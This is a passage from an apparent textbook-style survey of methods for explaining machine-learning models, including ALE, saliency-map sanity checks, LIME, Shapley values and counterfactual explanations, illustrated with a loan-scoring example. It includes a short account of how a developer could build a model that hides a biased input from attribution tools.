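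These tests favor ALE when inputs are correlated, and applied work has adopted it for this reason. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, uses ALE because partial dependence would include young workers with implausibly long service. However, if ALE's intervals are wide, the unrealistic cases return, and if they are narrow, they may contain too few cases for a reliable average. Gkolemis and colleagues avoid this problem by using the model's slope at each real case, which only works if the model has useful slopes.

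An ALE curve is also easy to misread, because it adds up the effects of small changes to different cases and doesn't predict what a large change would do to any one of them. In the example with equal inputs, a case with both inputs at 0 has an output of 1. Setting x₁ to 1 and leaving x₂ at 0 would reduce the output to 0, but the ALE curve falls by only 0.5 over the same range. Apley also warns against interpreting the curve for a single input on its own when inputs interact strongly.

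### Influence through proxies

Another problem is that a model's output can vary with a characteristic the model never receives, if that characteristic is correlated with one of its inputs. Suppose a second lender doesn't record ethnicity and uses the same formula, but subtracts 6 points from anyone whose postcode is in a certain district. If 80 percent of applicants from one ethnic group live there and 20 percent of those from another do, the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity, and the rule lowers the first group's scores by 4.8 points on average and the second's by 1.2.

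Nobody can detect this by changing the ethnicity input, since there isn't one. An auditor first has to find out the ethnicity of a sample of applicants from somewhere else, and can then proceed as follows:

1. Compare the groups' average scores. Say they are 31 and 36, a gap of 5 points.
2. Look for inputs that differ between the groups. Here these are postcode and income, which is 2.8 thousand lower on average in the first group.
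3. Run every applicant through the model again with the same postcode and all other inputs unchanged. The gap shrinks by 3.6 points, to 1.4.
4. Do the same with income, which accounts for the remaining 1.4 points.

The auditor doesn't need the formula for any of this. But with an opaque model, giving everyone the same postcode may create unrealistic applicants, as partial dependence does. Removing the postcode and retraining the model may not solve the lender's problem, because the new model could rely more heavily on another input that differs between the groups.

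These steps show that postcode influences the score and that the two groups tend to live in different places. Running the model can't show whether ethnicity influences the score through postcode, because that depends on why the groups live in different places. Landlords may have turned members of the first group away from other districts, in which case ethnicity affects where people live and therefore their scores. Alternatively, a family's place of origin may be a confounder that affects both ethnicity and address.

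An auditor can deal with confounders by comparing people who are alike in other respects, but has to choose those respects correctly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) states the standard rule, the back-door criterion. The variables the auditor holds constant must block every path between cause and effect that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause, and must not include anything the cause affects.

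The second condition can rule out a comparison that looks fair, such as one between applicants with equal incomes. If discrimination at work has lowered the first group's incomes, this comparison removes part of the effect the auditor is trying to measure. In the example, the influence of ethnicity is 5 points if ethnicity affects both address and income, 3.6 if it affects only address, and zero if it affects neither. All three values are consistent with the same model and records, so auditors should state their causal assumptions.

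### Gradients and saliency maps

Changing inputs one at a time is slow for an image model, which may have hundreds of thousands of them. Calculating the gradient is faster. The gradient contains one slope for each input, which is the rate at which the output would change if that input changed by a tiny amount. For the loan formula, the slopes are 0.5 for income and 2 for savings. Software can calculate all of a neural network's slopes together, in about the time it takes to run the network once. The method doesn't suit decision trees, because their outputs move in jumps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

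In an image model, the inputs are pixels and the output may be a score for a label such as "bird". A saliency map highlights the pixels that affect this score, with the brightest marking where a tiny change would alter it most. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends such methods for triage and debugging, but notes that they do not reveal how a network represents and uses the pixels.

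Slopes only describe very small changes. In the example with equal inputs, a case at 0.75 has a slope of zero, yet lowering x₁ to 0.1 would raise the output to 0.15. Plain gradient maps also look grainy. Researchers have therefore developed many variants:

- SmoothGrad averages the maps from several copies of the image with random noise added.
- Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while it works backwards through the network, which produces cleaner pictures.
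- Grad-CAM uses slopes at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, and produces a coarser map.
- Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes between a baseline image and the real one and multiplies by the difference.

The last two divide an output among the inputs, so they are closer to measures of importance, such as Shapley values and Quantitative Input Influence.

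### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

A person can test whether an input influences a score by changing that input and running the model again. To test a saliency map, they can blur or cover the bright regions and see whether the score falls. But a partly covered photograph may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it can be misleading.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the model instead. They reasoned that a map of what influences a trained network should look different once the network's weights are replaced with random numbers. On a large image classifier, they replaced the weights in 17 stages, from the output back towards the pixels, and compared each new map with the original. They also ran the test on smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

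Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed, even when nothing of the trained network remained. With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, a viewer could still make out the bird after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as though the network had learned to recognize it. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model, produced strikingly similar pictures. A convincing outline of a bird is therefore not evidence that the bird's shape influenced the output.

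#### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map should depend on the model but think the choice of images biased the result. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it, and two similar maps could both be right. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and both maps looked different from a random network's. It also passed the test with pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only one picture determined the label. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

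Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the scoring. They proved that maps of pure noise score very well when a common similarity measure is used, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Plain gradients are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well. Randomizing only the later layers also leaves the earlier ones intact. If the earlier layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the randomized network can't respond to it either, and a faithful map should stay dark there. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the images instead, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, the reverse of the ranking from randomization.

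These objections mean that the test can't rank methods by quality. But a map that stays the same after the entire network is randomized is still discredited, unless the same pixels would matter for the task anyway. Passing the test doesn't show that a map is accurate, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

#### Results from 2026

Researchers still use the test, and recent results vary with the explanation method and the layers randomized. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop diseases, SmoothGrad maps made after randomizing the network's final classifier had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The SmoothGrad correlation fell to about 0.3 only when the randomization reached earlier layers, which is consistent with Binder and colleagues' argument about what those layers preserve.

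The result of a randomization test can also depend on how similarity is measured. For one type of map in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the similarity after full randomization was 0.963 by one measure, close to the maximum of 1. But only 11 percent of the most important patches were still the same, where chance would give 10 percent. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar disagreement for LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches of an image. The ranking of the pixels changed a lot, but the maps kept much of their visual structure because the patch outlines come from the image itself.

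Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) compared networks that had learned different things, rather than using random networks. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and prepared three versions of the training data. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. They then applied five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients but not plain gradients, to the same test images with and without the watermark.

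The networks had learned different things. Those trained with the useful watermark ranked a dog above a cat 92 percent of the time on images like those in training, but only 79 percent when the watermark was no longer a clue. Networks trained on the evenly distributed watermark showed no such drop. The maps hardly reflected this difference. Whether the test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in how much importance the maps gave to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained only 2 to 3 percent.

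Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow eye-catching features of the image. They are probably right about these methods and networks, but some of the highlighting could be correct. A network that has never seen a watermark may still respond to one, and a network trained on evenly distributed watermarks may need to detect the mark to discount it. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the values, and in the 2018 experiment Integrated Gradients' response to randomization appeared in the signs. Neither point explains why the maps barely distinguished a network that relied on the watermark as a clue from one that did not.

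Someone who suspects that a watermark influences a network should therefore test this directly by adding the watermark to images without one and removing it from images that have it, rather than rely on a map that highlights it.

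## How much does each input matter?

Income, savings and the past default all influence the refused applicant's score, but the applicant can't tell from this which of them mattered most. Ranking them requires a measure of importance. Importance can mean how much an input contributes to the model's accuracy over a whole population, or how much it contributes to a single output, such as this applicant's score of 9.

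An input can contribute a lot to individual scores without improving accuracy. Suppose the lender's formula also added 10 points for surnames that begin with a vowel. That rule would raise some applicants' scores a lot, but it wouldn't help the lender predict who repays.

### Contribution to accuracy

The usual way to measure an input's contribution to accuracy is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The software measures the model's accuracy on cases with known outcomes, shuffles one input's values among those cases, and measures the accuracy again. The input's importance is the drop in accuracy between the two measurements.

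Suppose the lender has records of four loans from before it used the formula, and treats a score of 30 or more as a prediction of repayment:

| Borrower | Income | Savings | Past default | Guarantor | Score | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 5 | no | yes | 43 | yes |
| B | 60 | 4 | no | no | 38 | yes |
| C | 60 | 6 | yes | no | 27 | no |
| D | 40 | 2 | yes | no | 9 | no |

The formula predicts all four outcomes correctly. In one possible shuffle of the default column, the defaults move from C and D to A and B. The scores become 20, 23, 42 and 24, and only the prediction for D is still correct, so accuracy falls from 100 to 25 percent. Other shuffles reduce accuracy less, and software normally averages several. Accuracy averages 62.5 percent over all possible shuffles, so the default's importance is 37.5 percentage points. Income gets 6.25 points, while savings and the guarantor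 get zero. Savings affect every score in the table, but shuffling them never moves any score across the threshold.

A real calculation would use far more cases but have the same weaknesses. Shuffling creates unrealistic applicants, as partial dependence does. A low result also doesn't mean the information is useless, because the model may be getting it from another input.

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, propose a population measure that doesn't need known outcomes. They replace an input with an independent random copy, calculate the variance of the resulting change in the output, and divide it by twice the variance of the output, which gives a number between 0 and 1. This measures how much the outputs depend on an input, not whether the input makes them more accurate, so the surname rule could score high on it.

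### LIME: a simple model of one neighborhood

For a single output, one of the most popular methods is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, in four steps:

1. Describe the case as a set of on/off switches, such as whether each word appears in a text.
2. Create many variants by turning off switches at random, and run the model on each one.
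3. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case, so that close variants count more.
4. Fit a short weighted sum to the model's outputs, using those weights. Its coefficients are the importance values.

The weighted sum is a local surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. LIME chooses the surrogate that minimizes its weighted error plus a penalty for complexity, such as a limit on the number of terms.

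On the loan, turning off a switch could mean giving the applicant the baseline applicant's value. Only the default and the guarantor interact, so four combinations are enough to see what LIME does with them:

| Past default | Guarantor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes (applicant's value) | no (applicant's value) | 9 |
| yes (applicant's value) | yes (baseline value) | 9 |
| no (baseline value) | no (applicant's value) | 24 |
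| no (baseline value) | yes (baseline value) | 32 |

If all variants have equal weight and the surrogate may use every input, LIME gives the default −19 and the guarantor −4. If σ is very small, the variant with two changes has almost no weight, and the values approach −15 and 0. Each surrogate is accurate in its own neighborhood, but a person has to decide how large the neighborhood should be.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten words to classify any book or DVD review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90 percent of those words on average. It also exposed a flaw in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers.

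In another test, LIME's developers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible clue and 10 trusted the model. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the model. This is good evidence that LIME can reveal a flaw, although reliance on snow is easy to spot once LIME has highlighted it.

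### Integrated gradients and Quantitative Input Influence

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which use the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual case x. The attribution for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope, and the term in front is how far the input has moved. Applying this to the loan requires treating the default and the guarantor as numbers that can take any value from 0 to 1. The slope for the default rises steadily from −23 at the baseline to −15 at the applicant, averaging −19, and the default moves from 0 to 1, so it gets −19. The slope for the guarantor falls from 8 to 0, averaging 4, and the guarantor moves from 1 to 0, so it gets −4. Income gets −5 and savings get −6.

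For images, the baseline is often a black picture. An input that equals its baseline value always gets zero credit, so black pixels get none with this baseline, even if the network relies on them.

Quantitative Input Influence (QII), which Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed in 2016, starts by replacing one of the applicant's details with a random draw from the population, made without regard to the applicant's other details. It then subtracts the average resulting score from the actual score. If a quarter of applicants have a past default, replacing this applicant's default gives an average score of 20.25, so the default's influence is 9 − 20.25 = −11.25. The guarantor's influence is zero because replacing that detail doesn't change the score while the default remains.

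Changing one input at a time misses effects that inputs have only in combination. To capture these effects, QII also replaces sets of inputs and averages what each input adds to them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes QII's procedure as nearly identical to an earlier way of approximating Shapley values.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley published his method in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the players are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the gap between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Lundberg and Lee's version, SHAP, made the method popular in machine learning. The Shapley value of input i is

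φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The value function v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes an equivalent procedure that is easier to follow. It starts with the baseline applicant, switches the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages each input's changes.

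Four inputs have 24 possible orders. Income always changes the score by 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5, and savings always change it by 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. The other two inputs depend on which comes first:

| Order | Effect of the default | Effect of losing the guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Default first | −15 − 8 = −23 | 0 |
| Guarantor first | −15 | −8 |
| Average | −19 | −4 |

If the default comes first, it costs 15 points and also cancels the baseline applicant's 8 guarantor points, which leaves nothing for the guarantor to change. If the guarantor goes first, those 8 points go with it. Each order makes up half of the 24. The full attribution is

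−5 (income) − 6 (savings) − 19 (default) − 4 (guarantor) = −34 = 9 − 43

The guarantor input gets −4, even though finding a guarantor would not change this applicant's score. The applicant lacks the baseline's 8 guarantor points for two reasons, a default and no guarantor. Either one alone would remove all 8 points, so the Shapley value splits the loss equally between them.

The main argument for dividing the gap in this way is that no other method has all four of the following properties, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains:

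- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two inputs that contribute equally to every set get equal credit.
- Uninformativeness, or "dummy": an input that never changes the value gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's score is the sum of two other scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee derive Shapley values from a different set of properties. One is consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's attribution must not fall. They also prove that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights instead of its usual ones. KernelSHAP uses this result to estimate Shapley values for any model.

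Integrated gradients gave the same four numbers as Shapley values on the loan only because the formula is so simple. If a model calculates x²y and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, integrated gradients credit x with two thirds of the increase and y with one third, while Shapley values credit each with half.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the number of inputs. The loan has only 16 sets of inputs, but a model with 30 inputs has more than a billion. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every model. Software usually examines only a sample of the sets. For decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to avoid going through all the sets.

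### Compared with what?

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness result is much less useful than it sounds. It says that there is only one fair division for a given value function, but people have invented many value functions, and each gives different attributions. The simplest choice is the baseline. The next table keeps the refused applicant the same and changes only the applicant used for comparison:

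| Input | Baseline with guarantor (scores 43) | Same baseline, no guarantor (scores 35) | No income, savings, default or guarantor (scores 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −5 | +20 |
| Savings | −6 | −6 | +4 |
| Past default | −19 | −15 | −15 |
| Guarantor | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −34 | −26 | +9 |

Income counts against the refused applicant when the baseline is the successful applicant, but it is the strongest point in their favor when the baseline is all zeros. Both columns are correct, because an income of 40 is worth 20 points more than no income and 5 points less than an income of 50.

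An all-zero baseline is common in practice, but for a loan it describes an applicant the lender will probably never see. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that averages have problems too, and that there may be no single baseline that can represent missing information. For example, an average applicant might have a quarter of a past default, which no real person has. Many programs therefore fill in the missing inputs from many people, called a background population, and average the scores.

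### Credit for an input the model ignores

Software that uses a population must also choose which members to draw values from. If it has fixed the applicant's income at 40 and needs a value for savings, it can draw from all applicants, whatever they earn, or only from those with incomes near 40. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the results marginal and conditional Shapley values, respectively.

An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much this choice can matter. In terms of lending, imagine a model that gives homeowners a score of 1 and everybody else 0. It also receives a second input, whether the person pays property tax, but ignores it. Half the applicants own homes, and exactly those people pay the tax. For a homeowner, the two methods fill in the missing inputs as follows:

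| What the software knows | Average score, independent draws | Average score, conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Owns a home | 1 | 1 |
| Pays property tax | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for owning a home | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Credit for paying the tax | 0 | 0.25 |

With conditional draws, knowing that someone pays the tax reveals that they own a home, so the tax gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. This is consistent with the dummy property, because that property applies to the value function, and the conditional value function depends on the tax.

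This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available inputs. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well, while a single baseline gave them zero. They also found that when every value in the data is unique, exact conditioning gives all inputs equal credit, whatever the model does. If nobody else has an income of exactly 40,137, knowing the income identifies the applicant and therefore the score, and the same is true of every other input. Software can avoid this by also counting people with similar values, but nobody has a clear rule for how similar the values should be.

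Janzing and colleagues conclude that the draws should be independent. They treat the program's inputs as causes of its output, and setting a cause by hand breaks its connection to the other inputs. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional draws and used independent ones as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the definition itself should use independent draws.

Independent draws, like partial dependence, produce implausible people, such as a homeowner who pays no property tax. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, calculates conditional values for this reason.

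In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think each side is right for a different purpose. Someone asking about a particular model should use independent draws, while someone using a model to learn about the world may prefer conditional ones. They illustrate this with two experiments.

In the first, they trained a model on loans from LendingClub, a lending site, and let imaginary applicants reset their most important inputs to the average. Applicants who followed the rankings from independent draws reduced their predicted risk of default much faster. The result is less impressive than it looks because the model was a weighted sum. For such a model, the independent Shapley value is exactly the change in log odds from resetting an input to its average, so this method was almost certain to do better.

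Their second experiment was a better test. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional values found more of the 40 than independent draws did, because the trained model used some genes and made little or no use of others that carried similar information. Independent draws also gave better results with a different kind of model, which spreads its weights among correlated genes.

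Independent draws are the better choice for the refused applicant, because the applicant is asking about the lender's model. Conditional draws could help an auditor look for proxies, since they can give credit to a characteristic the model never receives if it is correlated with an input the model uses. But the auditor couldn't tell from that credit alone whether the model used the characteristic directly.

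Neither approach determines who deserves the credit in the real world. Gao and Zhao give the example of a video channel that copies another channel's videos. The two inputs are identical, but most people would give the original creator all the credit for the predicted revenue. Assigning credit this way requires knowing who copied whom, which isn't in the data.

### Testing importance by removing inputs

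If a ranking of inputs is accurate, removing the top inputs should change the output more than removing the others. Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues used two curves to test this on images. For a deletion curve, the software removes the highest-ranked parts of an image first and records how fast the model's score falls. For an insertion curve, it restores parts to a blurred image in the same order and records how fast the score rises.

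On the loan, removing an input can mean replacing it with the baseline value. The applicant's score should then rise quickly from 9 to 43:

| Order of replacement | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley ranking: default, savings, income, guarantor | 9 | 24 | 30 | 35 | 43 |
| The reverse order | 9 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 43 |
| Default, guarantor, savings, income | 9 | 24 | 32 | 38 | 43 |

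The Shapley ranking does much better than its reverse, but the third order beats it. Once the default is removed, a guarantor is worth 8 points, more than savings or income can add. Even exact Shapley values can miss the best result on this test, because they average over every order in which the inputs could be removed, and a deletion curve measures only one.

Another measure, infidelity, compares the changes an attribution predicts with the actual changes. The Shapley values predict that replacing only the guarantor will raise the score by 4, but the score doesn't change. They correctly predict that replacing both the guarantor and the default will raise it by 23. Infidelity therefore depends on which replacements the tester chooses, just as LIME's result depends on the size of the neighborhood.

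Removing inputs can also give misleading results because it creates cases unlike those the model was trained on, such as a photograph with part of it covered. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They remove the top-ranked inputs from all the data, train a new model on what remains, and check whether its accuracy falls more than it does after removing inputs at random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* considers this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation because it requires training a new model for each fraction of inputs removed.

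However, ROAR measures how much accuracy a retrained model loses without an input, which can differ from how much the original model relied on that input. In the homeowner example, the original model relies entirely on home ownership. If that input is removed, a new model can use property tax instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then suggest that home ownership was unimportant, although it determined every output of the original model.

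Testing an explanation on a model whose important inputs are already known avoids this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues' review classifiers are one example. In another approach for text, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues plant a word that reveals the answer, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Richard Tomsett and colleagues found that popular measures of fidelity agree only weakly, and that the best method by one measure is often the worst by another. A claim that one attribution method is more faithful than the rest therefore means little without the name of the measure.

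### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. All but one thought the importance scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

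Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods (LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) on models for rearrest risk, credit risk, news topics and photographs. For a neural network trained on the rearrest data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The disagreement was generally worse on the credit data, which had 20 inputs instead of 7. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank.

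The highest and lowest rank correlations both came from the photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches of an image, had a correlation of 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad measure influence, while gradient × input and integrated gradients measure importance. On the tabular data, the methods within each pair agreed well, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On the loan formula, the two measures rank the inputs differently, and both rankings are correct. Savings rank first by influence because their slope is 2, compared with 0.5 for income. Income ranks first by importance because gradient × input gives the applicant's income 0.5 × 40 = 20 and their savings 2 × 2 = 4.

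LIME and SHAP can disagree even though both measure importance. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared them in a study of credit risk with 17 inputs. Their top-ten lists shared eight inputs, while two random lists would share about six. The two methods' rankings of those eight showed no statistically significant agreement, and their rank correlation was 0.43 by one measure. LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A lender required to give an applicant the single most important reason would therefore give a different one depending on which method it used.

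Attributions can also differ between models when the method stays the same. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions and finds that their SHAP attributions still differ according to the type of model. The attributions for the lender's 500 trees could likewise differ from those for the formula, even though both make the same decision about every applicant.

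Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time it was available and gradient × input only 7 percent. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who said they had met such disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and another 36 percent had no clear way to decide. The study's headline figure, that 86 percent used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore comes from only about 12 people, though the study gives no evidence that practitioners have a good procedure.

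### Hiding a biased input

A dishonest developer can also build a model to mislead the explanation. LIME and SHAP usually run the model on made-up cases, many of which look unlike real people. The developer can build a model that detects these cases and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real people. The explanation then mostly describes the harmless rule.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that this can hide a biased input from both methods, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* also cites a 2025 paper on manipulating SHAP. Conditional draws would probably make the trick harder because their made-up cases look more realistic, but they would also assign credit to inputs the model doesn't use. An auditor with reason to distrust a lender should therefore compare the model's decisions about real applicants rather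 than rely on attributions the lender supplies.

### The defenders' replies and newer methods

Defenders of attribution accept much of this criticism but blame missing information more than the methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that they use the same baseline, value function and other settings. Otherwise, the disagreement reflects the difference in settings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each background population.

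This is a fair answer to anyone who expects a single true importance score, but it is less helpful to an applicant who receives four numbers without the settings that produced them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore proposes a checklist of ten items that researchers should report with their attributions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* suggests that whoever provides SHAP values should also report how stable they are and whether inputs interact strongly, and say in plain language what a reader can conclude. For the loan, such a card would have to mention the interaction between the default and the guarantor, because readers could otherwise misunderstand the −4 very easily.

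In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give up additivity, the requirement that when two scores are added, their attributions add too. They argue that additivity makes the Shapley value give the same attributions to too many different models, and they designed methods that keep the remaining properties. In their experiments, these methods did better on an insertion-style test than variants of the Shapley value that give up only efficiency. The loan example gives reason for caution about this result, because exact Shapley values can do worse on such a test even when they describe the model correctly.

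*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the value function with one based on logic. A simple version of the idea would check which sets of inputs are enough to ensure the output. For the refused applicant, income, savings and the default together ensure a score of 9, whether or not there is a guarantor, and no set missing any of the three does. The guarantor would then get zero, which many people would find more natural than −4. But the other three inputs would get equal credit, so the applicant would no longer learn that the default lowered the score by more than three times as much as the low savings did.

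## What would have to change for the output to be different?

The past default lowered the refused applicant's score more than anything else, but knowing this doesn't help them get the loan, because nobody can undo a default. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell define it as a statement that the model gave an output because certain inputs had certain values, and that other values would have led to a different output with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the change is as small as possible.

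The applicant scored 9 and needed 30, so the change has to add 21 points:

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Savings rise from 2 to 12.5 | 30 | approval |
| Income rises from 40 to 82 | 30 | approval |
| Income rises to 57.2 and savings to 8.2 | 30 | approval |
| The past default disappears | 24 | refusal |
| The past default disappears and a guarantor signs | 32 | approval |

Four of the five changes work. To choose between them, software needs a definition of "small".

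### Finding the nearest change

Wachter and colleagues search for the hypothetical applicant x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- f(x′) is the hypothetical applicant's score and y′ is the target, here 30. The squared difference penalizes a score that misses the target.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real applicant x and the hypothetical one. It penalizes large changes.
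- λ sets how much hitting the target matters compared with staying close. The software solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the score is close enough to the target.

In the loan example, with the distance defined below, a λ of 0.1 gives savings of 12.08 and a score of 29.17. Raising λ to 1 gives savings of 12.46 and a score of 29.92. The search approaches a score of 30 from below, so the software has to add a small margin, or the lender would refuse an applicant who followed the advice exactly.

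The distance must make a thousand of income comparable with a thousand of savings. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the input's typical spread and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k. To find it, the software takes the median of the input over all applicants, measures how far each applicant is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. A few very rich applicants hardly affect it.

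Suppose the spread is 10 for income and 3 for savings. The savings change then has a distance of 10.5 / 3 = 3.5, and the income change has a distance of 42 / 10 = 4.2, so the applicant should save more. If the spread of savings were 2, the savings change would have a distance of 5.25, and the applicant should earn more instead. The recommendation changes, with the same formula and the same applicant, because the other applicants' savings are less spread out.

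Measuring distance by adding up the changes, instead of squaring them first, favors solutions that change few inputs. With spreads of 10 and 3, a change of one spread changes the output by 6 points for savings and 5 for income, so the nearest solution changes only savings. Squared distances would favor the solution in the third row of the table, which changes both inputs moderately. Two moderate changes may be easier to make than a single larger one, though they are harder to explain.

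Wachter and colleagues show that the choice of distance can change the answer. They used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would give an average prediction. With unscaled squared distances, one student's GPA had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, although GPAs normally stop at 4. With the scaled distance, the student's GPA stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

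The search also produced values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data record it only as 0 or 1. When the search was limited to 0 and 1, the counterfactuals for both Black students in the example changed the student's race to white, which shows that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual that leaves an input unchanged is therefore no evidence that the model ignores that input.

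### Several options instead of one

An applicant who can't save much may be able to work longer hours, so a list of options may be more useful than just the smallest change. Wachter and colleagues suggest searching from several random starting points to find more options, but these searches often find the same one.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ together and rewards them for being different. It minimizes

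(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

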